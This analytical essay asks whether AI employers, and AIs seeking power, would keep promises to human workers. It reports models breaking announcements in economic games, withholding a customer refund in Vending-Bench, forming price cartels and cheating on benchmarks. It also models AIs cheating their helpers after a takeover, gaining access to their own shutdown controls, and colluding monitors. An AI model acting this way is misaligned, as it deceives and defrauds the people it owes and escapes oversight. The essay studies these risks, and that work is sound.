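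GPT-5.2 broke 96.7 percent of its announcements in this game, and Llama broke 98.4 percent. But Llama announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, so players in a group of five Llamas earned almost the full 3 each, while players in a GPT-5.2 group earned 2. The rate of broken promises therefore means little unless we know what was promised and who lost when the promise was broken.

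The rates also depended heavily on the game. GPT-5.2 broke only 15.3 percent of its announcements in a game about shared effort, and Claude's rate ranged from zero in that game to 61.9 percent in another.

The models often kept their announcements more reliably after the first round. In the dinner game, Claude broke every announcement in the first round, 6 percent in the second, and between 12 and 28 percent after that. In the game with the common pool, Claude and GPT-5.2 both broke at least 97 percent of their announcements at first and fewer than 10 percent later. A person hired for one errand would benefit little from this improvement, because they meet the AI in the first round.

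Models sometimes became more honest without treating each other better. When Claude and GPT-5.2 played the dinner game, they began by announcing the cheap dish and ordering the expensive one. By the fourth round, they still ordered the expensive dish but announced it truthfully. An AI employer that changed in the same way would offer lower wages instead of paying the ones it had promised.

Llama earned far less than the other models when it played with them. A single Llama player among four Claude players earned 0.02 per round, while the Claude players earned 2.62 each. Llama apparently acted as if their announcements were true. It did slightly worse when it announced last, after reading everyone else's announcement.

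In the games with the most broken promises, the model's private plan described the lie in advance more than 90 percent of the time. The planning prompt may have encouraged this, since it required the model to state separately what it would do and what it would say. A written plan may also differ from the process that produced the choice. An operator who reads these plans could still catch some broken promises before they happen, but a worker never sees the plans.

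Neither study tested secrecy or a known last round. Claude broke 8 percent of its announcements in the tenth and final round of the common-pool game, so it did not return to cheating at the end, but the prompt templates don't indicate which round is the last. Grubiak found in *Promises, image concerns, and excuses* that people mostly kept their promises when they would clearly be responsible for breaking them, but a significant number broke them when they had a plausible excuse. An AI employer has plenty of excuses, such as a frozen account or a mistake by another instance.

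### A promised refund that never arrived

Withholding a refund in a simulated business is more like withholding a wage than these games are. In Vending-Bench, a test by Andon Labs, a model runs a vending-machine company for a simulated year. Claude World, a fan site, quotes the instruction "Do whatever it takes to maximize your bank account balance". In one run, a customer named Bonnie complained about an expired Snickers bar. Claude Opus 4.6 promised her a $3.50 refund but then decided not to send it, reasoning that "every dollar counts". In its review of the year, the model listed not paying refunds as a strategy that had saved hundreds of dollars. Inc. reports that the company finished with about $8,017, so these savings were a small part of the total.

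Bonnie was not a real person, and a single run cannot show how often an AI would do this. But it is still the kind of case in question, because the AI owed a specific sum, had the money and did not pay.

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, though less than earlier models, and that the company found none of the earlier models' other deceptive behavior. Twelve days later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described Claude Fable 5 as a partial step back. The model lied to a supplier about a competing quote, and in one passage it reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were part of the simulation. In other simulations it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, two models equally prone to forming cartels would show a gap that large about one time in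 ten.

In August, Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reported on a contest among three models that could email one another. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it. Undercutting a price cartel is good for customers, so this is weak evidence of how the model would treat someone it owed money.

Andon Market's staff had a practical interest in these results, since their manager ran on both Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 at different times.

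### How much people entrust to an AI

*Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) reports an online experiment in which 2,905 people played five games for money. In one of them, a simple trust game, 74 percent of players relied on their partner when the partner made the decision, but only 62 percent did when ChatGPT decided on the partner's behalf.

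ChatGPT's choices affected real payments. Each pair received the payoffs from one randomly selected interaction, and the person ChatGPT represented kept its earnings. The procedure did not require the researchers to lie about the partner. In the open version, players gave one answer in case a human was deciding and a separate answer in case ChatGPT was. In the hidden version, they did not learn whether they faced a human or ChatGPT.

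Players in the hidden version trusted their partners about as much as players who knew they faced a human, even though they expected other people to delegate to ChatGPT. An AI employer therefore loses trust by disclosing that it is an AI, which gives it a reason to withhold that fact, as Luna did with some applicants. Participants also handed ChatGPT more of their decisions when their partners would not find out (41 percent) than when they would (38 percent).

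People were also a little less trustworthy towards the AI. They returned 2.35 on average when ChatGPT had decided to trust them and 2.55 when a person had. Workers paid in advance might likewise be a little less trustworthy towards an AI employer. But a human kept ChatGPT's earnings, so the experiment cannot show how people would treat an AI that acts for itself.

*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* comes closer to that case. The 2025 study gave each participant 100 points, which counted toward a cash bonus, and let them send any part to an AI. The AI received triple that amount and chose how much to return. The researchers told participants that the AI's goal was to maximize its own points, though these presumably went to nobody. The effect of the AI's design on trust differed between countries. The study had no human partner for comparison.

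People can trust an AI more than a human when they don't know it is an AI. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), participants chatted for seven days with two partners, who followed the same script for winning the trust of a romance-scam victim. The researchers revealed only afterwards that one partner was a language model. Participants trusted it more than the human and sent it 70 to 80 percent of their messages. Once told that one partner was an AI, 20 of 22 correctly identified it. The study was small and measured trust by survey, but it gives workers a reason to discount friendliness, because the more trusted partner was following a scammer's script.

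### No direct test of an AI that owes wages

None of these experiments involves an AI that owes a person wages for finished work and can choose to keep the money, and such an experiment may not exist yet. The closest is *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025), in which a manager scored people's work as they did it and the score determined their real pay. Workers under an AI manager earned 40 percent less than those under human managers because the AI graded more harshly. A second AI system cut pay by 60 percent. Workers under the first AI stayed as motivated as those under human managers because they did not see the lower pay as less fair.

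The AI in this experiment set wages and broke no promise about them. But an employer that judges the work can save money by grading harshly, and the experiment suggests that workers may be slow to object when the grader is an AI. On a marketplace where whoever posts the job also approves the work, a worker could lose pay this way without being able to point to a broken promise.

Researchers could test wage promises directly. They could let an AI promise a wage for a real errand, receive the photographs and then decide whether to release the money from a budget it could spend on something else. They could vary the wage, the worker's ability to complain and the prospect of another job, and pay anyone the AI had cheated once the experiment was over. They would need about 430 workers for each AI to have a good chance of telling one that pays 95 percent of the time from one that pays 90 percent.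 At 100 per errand, wages alone would come to about 86,000.

Promises to protect workers would be much harder to test, because it would be unethical to arrange 860 accidents, each costing 20,000, to see whether an AI covers the bills. They will probably be tested only in simulations, where the AI may notice that no one is hurt.

### Small tests and large temptations

A model's good behavior in a small game is weak evidence for a worker facing a much larger risk, partly because the model may recognize the test. No number of trials would distinguish a reliable model from an opportunistic one that keeps every promise it thinks researchers are watching.

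Models probably don't always recognize tests, so longer tests have some value. Suppose a worker thinks a model is equally likely to be reliable or opportunistic. A reliable model keeps 99 percent of its promises, and an opportunistic one keeps 95 percent in tests because it sometimes mistakes a test for real use and breaks its promise. If the model keeps 20 promises out of 20, the chance that it is reliable rises from 50 to only 70 percent, while 100 out of 100 would raise it to 98 percent.

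A model can also behave worse when it notices that it is in a simulation. Fable 5 considered skipping a payment because the customers were not real, and it might have paid real ones. So a bad result in a simulation doesn't prove that the model would cheat a real worker, but an employer's honesty shouldn't depend on whether it believes the worker is real.

The stakes in these experiments may also not matter to the model. *Measuring an artificial intelligence agent's trust in humans using machine incentives*, an early experiment with an OpenAI model, found that the model trusted a human more often when the incentives were real than when they were hypothetical, but the size of the incentives made no apparent difference. The model might act the same way at any stake, but it could just as well be that none of the amounts mattered to it, so the experiment never tempted it. Games played for points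 cannot offer a share of real power, which might matter to a model a great deal.

Good conduct in one game may not carry over to another. In the game about shared effort, everyone's reward depends on whoever does the least, so a player who slacks off usually loses too. Claude Opus 4.6 kept all 1,000 of its announcements in that game, but broke 61.9 percent in a game where each player hopes someone else will volunteer for a burdensome task. Even a thousand kept promises are weak evidence if the model would not have gained by breaking them. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025) similarly found that language models' behavior differed more from people's in a repeated trust game than in a single round.

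Finally, test results apply to the version of a model that was tested. *Social Priors* (2026) gave models $10 in a trust game and measured how much they sent to a stranger. The original version of the model OLMo sent $2.30. After further training on prosocial material it sent $3.40, and after antisocial training it sent $1.10. Both retrained versions predicted that they would get back about $13 if they sent the full $10, so asking for that prediction would not have revealed the change in how much they sent. The experiment measured trust rather than repayment, but it shows how much further training can change a model's behavior while its name stays the same.

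### The case for a stable disposition

The opposing view is that consistent conduct across many settings is evidence of a disposition, even if no single setting proves much. Employers judge people this way when they ask several referees about small matters. A model would also have to recognize every test to keep a bad disposition hidden.

The results of *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* offer some support. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer all five times in 92.7 percent of scenarios, although Qwen3-30B did so in only 22.2 percent. GPT-5's rate of broken promises varied between games, from 83 percent in one to 50 percent in another, but in four of the six games it exactly matched the rate of a player that always takes the most profitable action, given what the others have announced. This pattern is stable, but it would be bad for a worker whose employer profits by not paying. Since the prompt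 told GPT-5 to maximize its payout, the pattern may come from that instruction rather than from the model's own tendencies. The worker would then need to know what the operator had told the AI to do.

Tests of how often AI models cheat on tasks provide related evidence, though they do not measure whether an AI pays workers. The security company Gray Swan runs the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which compares AI models on 17 criteria, including how often they exploit a flaw in a task's scoring instead of doing the task. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that the rates of cheating over 25 scenarios ranged from 0.8 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 4.1 percent and Grok 4.7 at 50.9 percent.

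A second test ranked the models similarly. According to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, the Center for AI Safety's CheatBench put the cheating rate at 11 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 75 percent for Gemini and 78 percent for Grok. Two organizations using different tasks found Claude much less prone to cheating than Grok, which is hard to explain if the models have no stable tendencies. But the rates differed between the two tests, so neither test's rates can be used to estimate what a model would do in a new setting.

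Gray Swan, as quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, argues that cheating when little is at stake is a warning about how a model may act when the stakes are higher. Breaking a promise for a few points shows that a model can ignore its promises. Keeping one is weaker evidence about high-stakes behavior, because a few points may not have tempted the model. Gray Swan adds that even a low rate of cheating matters when agents get many chances to cheat. If an agent has a 0.8 percent probability of cheating at each chance, and the chances are independent, it has a 55 percent probability of cheating at least once in 100 chances.

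Instructions can reduce cheating as well as encourage it. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that simple rules such as "Do your own work" can sometimes limit it. An operator could likewise tell its AI to honor every promise to a worker, and researchers could measure the effect. But workers usually can't see the instructions or identify the model, so they would still have to trust what the operator says about them.

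## Rewards promised for help in gaining power

An AI that pays its workers reliably today may stop once it no longer needs them. This risk is greatest when it asks people to help it gain power and promises to reward them only after it succeeds. By then it will already have the power, and courts, insurers and the workers themselves may be unable to hold it to its promise.

*The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (Myerson, 2008) models a leader who needs captains to win power and could save money by cheating them of their promised rewards afterwards.

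### A leader and his captains

The model is set on an island whose ruler collects taxes. A leader becomes ruler by defeating the previous one in battle, and stays in power by defeating each later challenger. He promises his captains a regular income for as long as he rules. But he needs them only in battle, so between battles he could keep their pay for himself.

The model uses these symbols:

- R is the ruler's income per year.
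- n is the number of captains, and y is the yearly pay of each.
- c is what a battle costs each captain in effort and danger.
- d is the discount rate, the yearly rate at which everyone marks down future income.
- L is the average number of challengers per year.
- p is the leader's chance of winning a battle with n captains on his side.

A captain will fight only if the pay is at least

y = c(d + L)/p.

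Suppose R = 100, n = 10, c = 5, d = 0.05, p = 0.5 and L = 0.2, which means a challenger appears every five years on average. The lowest acceptable pay is then 5 × (0.05 + 0.2)/0.5 = 2.5 a year. At the time of victory, 2.5 a year until the next challenger appears is worth 2.5/0.25 = 10. An even chance of getting 10 is worth 5, which just covers the cost of the battle.

Once the leader is in power, keeping his promises is worth

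V = (R − ny)/(d + L − Lp).

The top of the fraction is what he has left after paying the captains. The bottom is the discount rate plus the rate at which he expects to lose power, which is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 a year. In the example, V is 75/0.15 = 500.

### Who finds out when the leader cheats

Myerson compares leaders by what happens after they cheat a captain. An absolute leader deals with each captain separately, so only those he cheats stop fighting for him, because the others don't find out. When a leader has a court, his captains meet and talk. If the court is weak, they all refuse to fight for him again, but he stays in power until the next challenger arrives. If the court is strong, he falls at once.

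In each case, the leader must pay the captains at least the lowest wage they will accept, and he must do at least as well by paying them as by cheating. In the table, V(k) is what an absolute leader gets if he pays only k captains the agreed wage, and v(n) is what a leader gets if he pays all n captains the lowest wage they will accept.

| Leader | Condition for keeping his promises | Keeping them | Cheating |
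|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | V(n) ≥ V(k) for every k from 0 to n | 500 | 491 if he cheats one captain, 400 if he cheats all ten |
| Weak court | v(n) ≥ R/(d + L) | 500 | 400 |
| Strong court | v(n) ≥ 0 | 500 | 0 |

The figure of 491 depends on Myerson's assumption that a leader with n captains beats a rival with m captains with probability nˢ/(nˢ + mˢ). He sets s at 1.5 in his numerical example. If each side has ten captains, a leader who cheats one of his saves 2.5 a year, but his chance of winning falls from 50 to 46 percent.

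All three leaders would keep their promises here because the force is small. In Myerson's own example, with an income of 90, an absolute leader can't recruit anybody once rivals have more than about 12 captains. The limit is about 16 for a leader with a weak court and about 38 for one with a strong court. Competition between leaders with strong courts drives each side to 30 captains, who together receive 83 percent of the income. Against such rivals, a leader whose supporters can't depose him would get no supporters, so he would do better to give them that power.

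Some rulers, such as Ivan the Terrible and Stalin, have abused their own supporters anyway. Myerson treats such cases as exceptions in which early supporters failed to foresee how the leader would behave. The model therefore predicts what well-informed captains would do, but real helpers may not see a betrayal coming.

### When no challenger can arise

Under a weak court, a leader can credibly pay out at most a fraction pL/(d + L) of his income. In the example, this limit is 40 percent, safely above the captains' 25 percent. But the limit falls as challengers become rarer.

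We can infer what happens when nobody can ever challenge the leader, a case Myerson doesn't work through, by setting L to zero in his formulas. If the leader still owes each captain 2.5 a year, keeping his promises is worth 75/0.05 = 1,500 and cheating is worth 100/0.05 = 2,000. Complete security therefore triples the value of keeping his promises and multiplies the value of cheating by five. The difference of 500 is the captains' future pay, which the leader can now keep at no risk.

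With pay fixed at 2.5, the leader does better by cheating if challengers appear less than once every 20 years on average. An AI that gained lasting control of the world's weapons and computers might expect to wait much longer than that for a challenger. If its helpers foresaw this, they would refuse to help, and the AI would be worse off too.

### What a strong court would need against an AI

A strong court could restrain even a ruler with no outside challengers, provided the captains themselves could depose him. If their attempt would succeed with probability q, and a failed attempt would cost him nothing, cheating would be worth 2,000(1 − q) to him. He would therefore keep his promises if q were at least 25 percent, the share of his income that he owes them. If he owed them 1 percent, a 1 percent chance of being deposed would be enough.

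An AI's helpers would have to find out that it had cheated one of them before they could form such a court. Myerson suggests that a secret organization like al-Qaeda may depend on a safe place where members can meet their leaders. People an AI hires separately online have no such place. If they set up a group chat, the AI could join under several names and say that everyone had been paid.

The members would also have to see a leader who cheats one of them as a threat to them all. Myerson notes that a leader may cheat people his courtiers regard as outsiders without losing the courtiers' trust. If an AI's most useful supporters were other AI systems, its human helpers could be the outsiders.

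Finally, the court would need some way to stop the AI, such as control over electricity or chips that it could not get elsewhere. In the bargaining model in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026), if several identical groups can supply what an AI needs, they undercut one another until each gets no more than it would have had without a deal. A group gains leverage only if nobody can undercut it, and even then it may have no interest in using that leverage to get the AI's former helpers paid.

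The court would have to keep this control after the AI gained power. An AI seeking power has a reason to ask for that control beforehand, for example by hiring someone to give it access to the system that can shut it down. A worker who agreed would give up the best guarantee of their own reward.

### Why Yudkowsky and Soares expect betrayal

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, they imagine a young AI that humans could still shut down. It promises that if humans let it grow into a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, it will spend a large part of the universe's resources on a future that humans would find wonderful. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humans should refuse, because the AI would have neither the honor nor a practical reason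 to keep its word.

Yudkowsky and Soares trace human honor to our evolution. People who dealt with one another repeatedly gained from a reputation for honesty. Natural selection could not easily produce a brain that kept promises only when reputation was at stake, so it produced a general dislike of cheating, which is why people sometimes keep a promise that no longer benefits them. Developers train AI systems by gradient descent, a method that repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers to improve its performance. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that this would produce the same general dislike. They expect that an AI trained specifically to keep deals would end up with some distorted version of that goal that didn't help people.

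People are also more likely to break their promises when they become much stronger than the other side. Yudkowsky and Soares point to European colonists who signed treaties with Native Americans and later drove them off the land. They acknowledge that colonists mostly kept some of these deals, and that some rulers rewarded even their foreign supporters generously.

Their practical argument, which is close to Myerson's, is that nobody could punish a superintelligence for breaking its promise, so it would gain nothing by giving up resources. They accept that weaker AIs may keep deals, especially if developers have trained them to talk like honorable people. But they think of the later superintelligence as a different person, whom even a sincere earlier AI can't bind, much as few adults feel obliged to keep promises they made at the age of four.

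A shared danger would not make an AI's promise credible. Suppose a careless developer is two months from building another AI that would destroy both humanity and the first AI. Both would badly want a deal, and the first AI might intend to honor it. But humans could not tell whether the AI was sincere, lying or wrong about what it would become, because it would make the same promise in each case.

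Yudkowsky and Soares compare trusting an AI's promise of a reward to buying a used car for $8,000 when a working one is worth $10,000 to the buyer and a broken one is worth nothing. The buyer should accept only if the chance that the car works is above 80 percent, and the salesman's assurances don't change that chance if dishonest salesmen give the same assurances as honest ones. A clever salesman may also be honest with mechanics and cheat everyone else.

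The argument about honor is a prediction that no experiment can yet test on a superintelligence. The practical argument is stronger because it needs fewer assumptions. If the AI doesn't care about its promises and nobody can make it regret breaking them, it has no reason to pay.

### A promiser whom others can read

Yudkowsky and Soares allow one exception. If the other side can see beforehand whether the promiser will keep a promise, the promise can be binding even though the promiser will later be free to break it.

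*Reasons and Persons* (Parfit 1984) describes a man whose car breaks down in a desert at midnight. He offers the only passing driver a large reward to take him home, where he keeps his money. But he never does anything that he believes will be worse for himself, and he can't lie without blushing. He knows he won't pay once he is home, because paying would then only cost him money. The driver can see this and leaves him there for the night. The man would have been better off if he were someone who kept promises even when keeping them was worse for him.

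*Functional Decision Theory* (2017), an earlier paper by Yudkowsky and Soares, raises the stakes in this problem, known as Parfit's hitchhiker. The traveler will die without a ride, which would be as bad as losing $1,000,000. The driver wants $1,000 on arrival and detects lies with 99 percent accuracy. If the driver judges honest and dishonest travelers equally well, the average losses are:

- for a traveler who would pay, 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = $10,990
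- for a traveler who would not pay, 0.99 × 1,000,000 = $990,000

Philosophers disagree about whether it is rational to pay after reaching the city. Causal decision theory compares acts by what they will cause from now on, so it recommends keeping the $1,000. Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares defend, compares the choices that the traveler's way of deciding could produce, taking into account that the driver has already predicted the result. It recommends paying, because travelers who decide that way get the ride. Parfit explains that a theory of pure self-interest can imply both that people should become trustworthy and that the later payment is irrational. A helper only needs to know whether the AI would pay.

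With these stakes, the traveler does better by being someone who pays, even if the driver's judgment is right just over 50 percent of the time. An AI with a lot to gain from human help could likewise have reason to become trustworthy, even if people were only slightly better than chance at judging whether it would keep its promises.

But slight accuracy would not make it safe for people to help. Suppose only one AI in ten would pay, and a test judges both kinds correctly 60 percent of the time. An AI that passed would still have only about a 14 percent chance of being one that pays:

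(0.6 × 0.1)/(0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9) ≈ 0.14.

If an AI could work out how to pass the test without intending to pay, passing would tell people nothing.

### FairBot: cooperation by proof

Computer programs can be much easier to read than travelers. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies programs that see each other's code before they play the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

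A program that cooperated only with exact copies of itself would defect against an equally trustworthy program written in another language. The researchers instead studied FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers.

When two FairBots meet, each seems to be waiting for the other. Yet they cooperate, for the following reason:

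1. Let A be the statement "both FairBots cooperate".
2. If a proof of A exists, each FairBot can find it, learn that the other will cooperate, and cooperate too. So if A is provable, A is true.
3. Peano arithmetic can itself prove the conclusion of step 2.
4. According to Löb's theorem, a result in logic from the 1950s, whenever Peano arithmetic can prove "if A is provable, then A", it can also prove A.

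Each FairBot therefore finds the proof it needs. As long as the axioms prove only true statements about the programs, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. Levine reports in *Math for AI safety* (2026) that researchers have since checked this kind of cooperation in Lean, the language also used to verify the Airlock's theorems. A practical FairBot has to limit the length of the proofs it searches, and mathematicians don't yet know how long that search must be.

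Another weakness of FairBot is that it cooperates even with a program that cooperates with everyone. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to exploit such programs. It cooperates only if it can prove both that the other program will cooperate with it and that the other program would defect against one that always defects. PrudentBot and FairBot still cooperate with each other. A worker who would help an AI whether or not it planned to pay would give an AI like PrudentBot no reason to pay.

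### Why humans cannot use the exception

Yudkowsky and Soares think two superintelligences could make deals this way, but humans could not. People would need to understand the present AI and also predict what it would decide after becoming a superintelligence. The AI could offer them tools for this, but they could not tell whether the tools worked, because an AI clever enough to build good safeguards could also leave a way around them.

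The FairBot result doesn't cover this situation, because two FairBots have fixed code and choose at the same time. Here the helper acts first, and the AI may rewrite itself before the reward is due, so a useful proof would have to cover every later version of the AI. The AI also can't read the helper the way one program can read another's code. Levine notes that people reveal their intentions only partly, through cues such as tone of voice and facial expression, and otherwise rely on costlier devices such as contracts and audits.

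Better methods for interpreting AI systems could weaken the objection. But a helper would need to know what the AI will do once it is in power, which is much harder to establish than whether it is lying now.

Readable AIs would also bring new dangers. Levine warns that AI agents able to read one another could work together against the people they serve, who might not notice. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) adds that the ability to make binding commitments could enable extortion. An AI that could prove it would reward its helpers might also be able to make credible threats against anyone who refused to help.

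### If the AI still needs people

An AI that takes power may need people for years to run power stations, repair machines and make chips. Mohseni measures this dependence by the share of the AI's output that would disappear without human cooperation. If that share is 30 percent, an AI that doesn't care about people would give up at most 30 percent of its resources to keep them working. The limit falls to zero as machines take over the work people still do.

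This gives the AI a reason to pay the people it needs now, who may not be the ones who helped it win. It might need electricians for ten years but have no further use for a worker who gave it a password. Myerson similarly observes that a ruler who can freely recruit new supporters has no reason to pay the old ones. The worker would benefit from the AI's incentive to pay only if the electricians would stop working when they heard that the AI had cheated its earlier helpers.

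Even a helper the AI still needed could lose the later payments. At a discount rate of 5 percent, a promise of 2.5 a year forever is worth 50 today. If the payments stop after ten years, they are worth only about 20.

Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, is more optimistic about an AI that rules alone. If it took everything, people would have little reason to produce more, so a patient AI would do better to tax them. Suppose it could take either 100 this year and 20 in every later year, or 60 every year. It would choose 60 every year if it gave each year at least half the weight of the year before. An AI that expects to exist for a very long time might easily be that patient.

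But this gives the AI a reason to leave people with enough to keep working, not to reward those who helped it. In Thompson's model, the ruling AI never pays for what it takes. It would tax former helpers like anyone else, and those too old or ill to work would have nothing for it to tax.

### If rival AIs remain

Rival AIs would keep the rate of challenges above zero, which matters a great deal in Myerson's model. With one serious challenge every five years, as in the example, the leader does better by paying his captains. But the model assumes that he can't win without them, and an AI fighting other AIs might do well without people.

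Suppose the AI wins half its battles with human help and a share w without it. If it cheats its helpers and they all leave, its position is worth

100/(0.25 − 0.2w).

This exceeds 500 whenever w is above 0.25, so an AI that could win more than a quarter of its battles alone would do better by cheating, even if challengers were as frequent as before. The presence of rivals protects human helpers only if human help makes a large difference to who wins.

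People might also move to a rival AI that treated them better. Thompson calls this a "market for theft", in which each AI takes less than it could so that people don't leave. This works only if people can move and the AIs don't agree to treat them equally badly. Such an agreement is easier if the AIs can read one another well enough to cooperate. Mohseni finds that competition between AIs can increase what people receive, but only up to the value of what people add.

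Rival AIs could also learn about a broken promise and trust the cheater less. But an AI that cheated a human helper might still be a reliable partner for other AIs because, unlike the human, they could punish it. European governments, for example, kept making treaties with one another after breaking their treaties with Native Americans.

### If the reward costs almost nothing

Paying for a few people to live comfortably would be a tiny expense for an AI that controlled the world economy. The captains in the example received a quarter of the ruler's income, whereas an AI might owe its helpers less than a billionth of its own.

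An AI that doesn't care about its helpers, and faces no challengers and no court, gains a little by keeping the money it promised them, even if paying would cost it little. As Mohseni argues, growth makes people cheap to satisfy without giving such an AI a reason to satisfy them.

However, even a weak reason to pay can be enough when the reward is a tiny share of the AI's wealth. If cheating increased the AI's chance of losing everything by one in a million, it would do better to pay any reward that cost less than a millionth of its wealth. It might worry that a hidden rival punishes cheating, or suspect that its apparent victory was a test. This seems to me the most promising reply, but it works only if cheating is riskier than paying. The AI might think it just as likely that someone would punish it for bribing people to help it.

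A little concern for people might also be enough. Mohseni's AI gives a weight a to human welfare and 1 − a to its own goal. It will pay a reward if

a ≥ cost/(cost + benefit),

where the cost is what its own goal loses and the benefit is what the helper gains. If the cost is 1 and the benefit is 100, a weight of 1 percent is enough. But if the AI later becomes able to achieve 10,000 times as much with the same resources, the cost rises to 10,000 and the required weight to 99 percent. This assumes that the AI always wants more and that its ability to use resources grows much faster than the helper's. If its goal can be satisfied, or if growth raises the helper's benefit as well, the required weight need not rise so far.

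If the AI wants nothing that people have, it loses nothing by leaving them alone. A promise not to harm a helper might then be easier to keep than a promise to pay one, though protection is usually the harder promise to keep. But an AI that could use all the land and energy it can get would still compete with people for them, and could leave a helper unable to afford food without attacking anyone.

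### If trained honesty lasts

An AI might keep its word simply because its developers trained it to be honest. Tests of current models give mixed results. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, even AI agents designed to act fairly occasionally broke agreements to cooperate, though the human participants broke them often.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect such training to fail once an AI becomes superintelligent. They may be right, but their argument doesn't show that the training must fail. Developers can train an AI on promises directly, which evolution could not do for people, and an honest AI might take care to preserve its honesty when it improves itself. A helper would still have no good way to tell whether the AI had stayed honest.

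Even if one AI stayed honest, less honest versions could spread faster because they kept more resources. Mohseni works out when this would happen. Suppose honest versions give 10 percent of their resources to people and dishonest ones give nothing. If monitors catch half the dishonest versions, they must take more than 20 percent of each caught version's resources to keep dishonesty from spreading. If they take 40 percent, honesty can survive.

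But if the monitors are AIs from the same population, and dishonest ones never report each other, the outcome depends on how many are already dishonest. With the 40 percent penalty, honesty recovers if fewer than half are dishonest and disappears if more than half are. Rewards for a few helpers would take far less than 10 percent, so competition would put little pressure on an AI to drop the rewards. A more serious danger for the helpers is that a version that doesn't care about people wins for other reasons, and they lose their rewards when everyone else loses their share.

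### Payment before victory

A helper who receives the reward before the AI wins doesn't need to predict what the AI will do afterwards. In Myerson's example, the promise of 2.5 a year is worth 5 to a captain just before the battle, because there is an even chance of an income worth 10. The leader could instead offer each captain 5 in cash, but ten captains would cost him 50, which he may not have before he rules the island. An AI seeking power may also lack the money to reward its helpers before it wins.

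But a captain could take the 5 and stay at home, so Myerson concludes that only pay expected after a battle can motivate captains to fight in it. He finds, however, that an absolute leader who can replace his captains must pay a new captain y/L in advance to gain his trust. In the example, this is 12.5, or five years' wages. The payment helps to prove that the leader hasn't recruited more captains than he will want to keep. If challengers came only every 20 years, the advance would be 20 years' wages.

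Thompson describes a case in which even an overwhelmingly strong AI would pay in advance. The AI can steal only what people have already made. If they produce only enough to live on, stealing gains it almost nothing, so a patient AI does better by paying them to produce more. Once paid, people deliver, because otherwise the AI would take what little they have.

Helpers can use the same leverage by working in small, separately paid steps, as Schelling recommends. But they would need full payment before the last step, since they would have nothing left to withhold after it. Mohseni similarly recommends that society build any mechanism for committing AI to future terms while humans can still halt AI development, since the AI would later negotiate those terms from a stronger position.

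An AI strong enough to ignore its promises may also be strong enough to take back money it has already paid, or to make that money worthless by changing the economy. Payment in advance is safest if the helper has already spent it on something the AI can't reverse, such as a medical operation.

An advance payment can't secure an AI's promise to treat people well after it takes power. A photographer cheated by an AI loses 40 and can refuse its next job. If an AI breaks its promise to someone who helped it take power, that person has to live under its rule, and so does everyone else, including people who never agreed to the deal.
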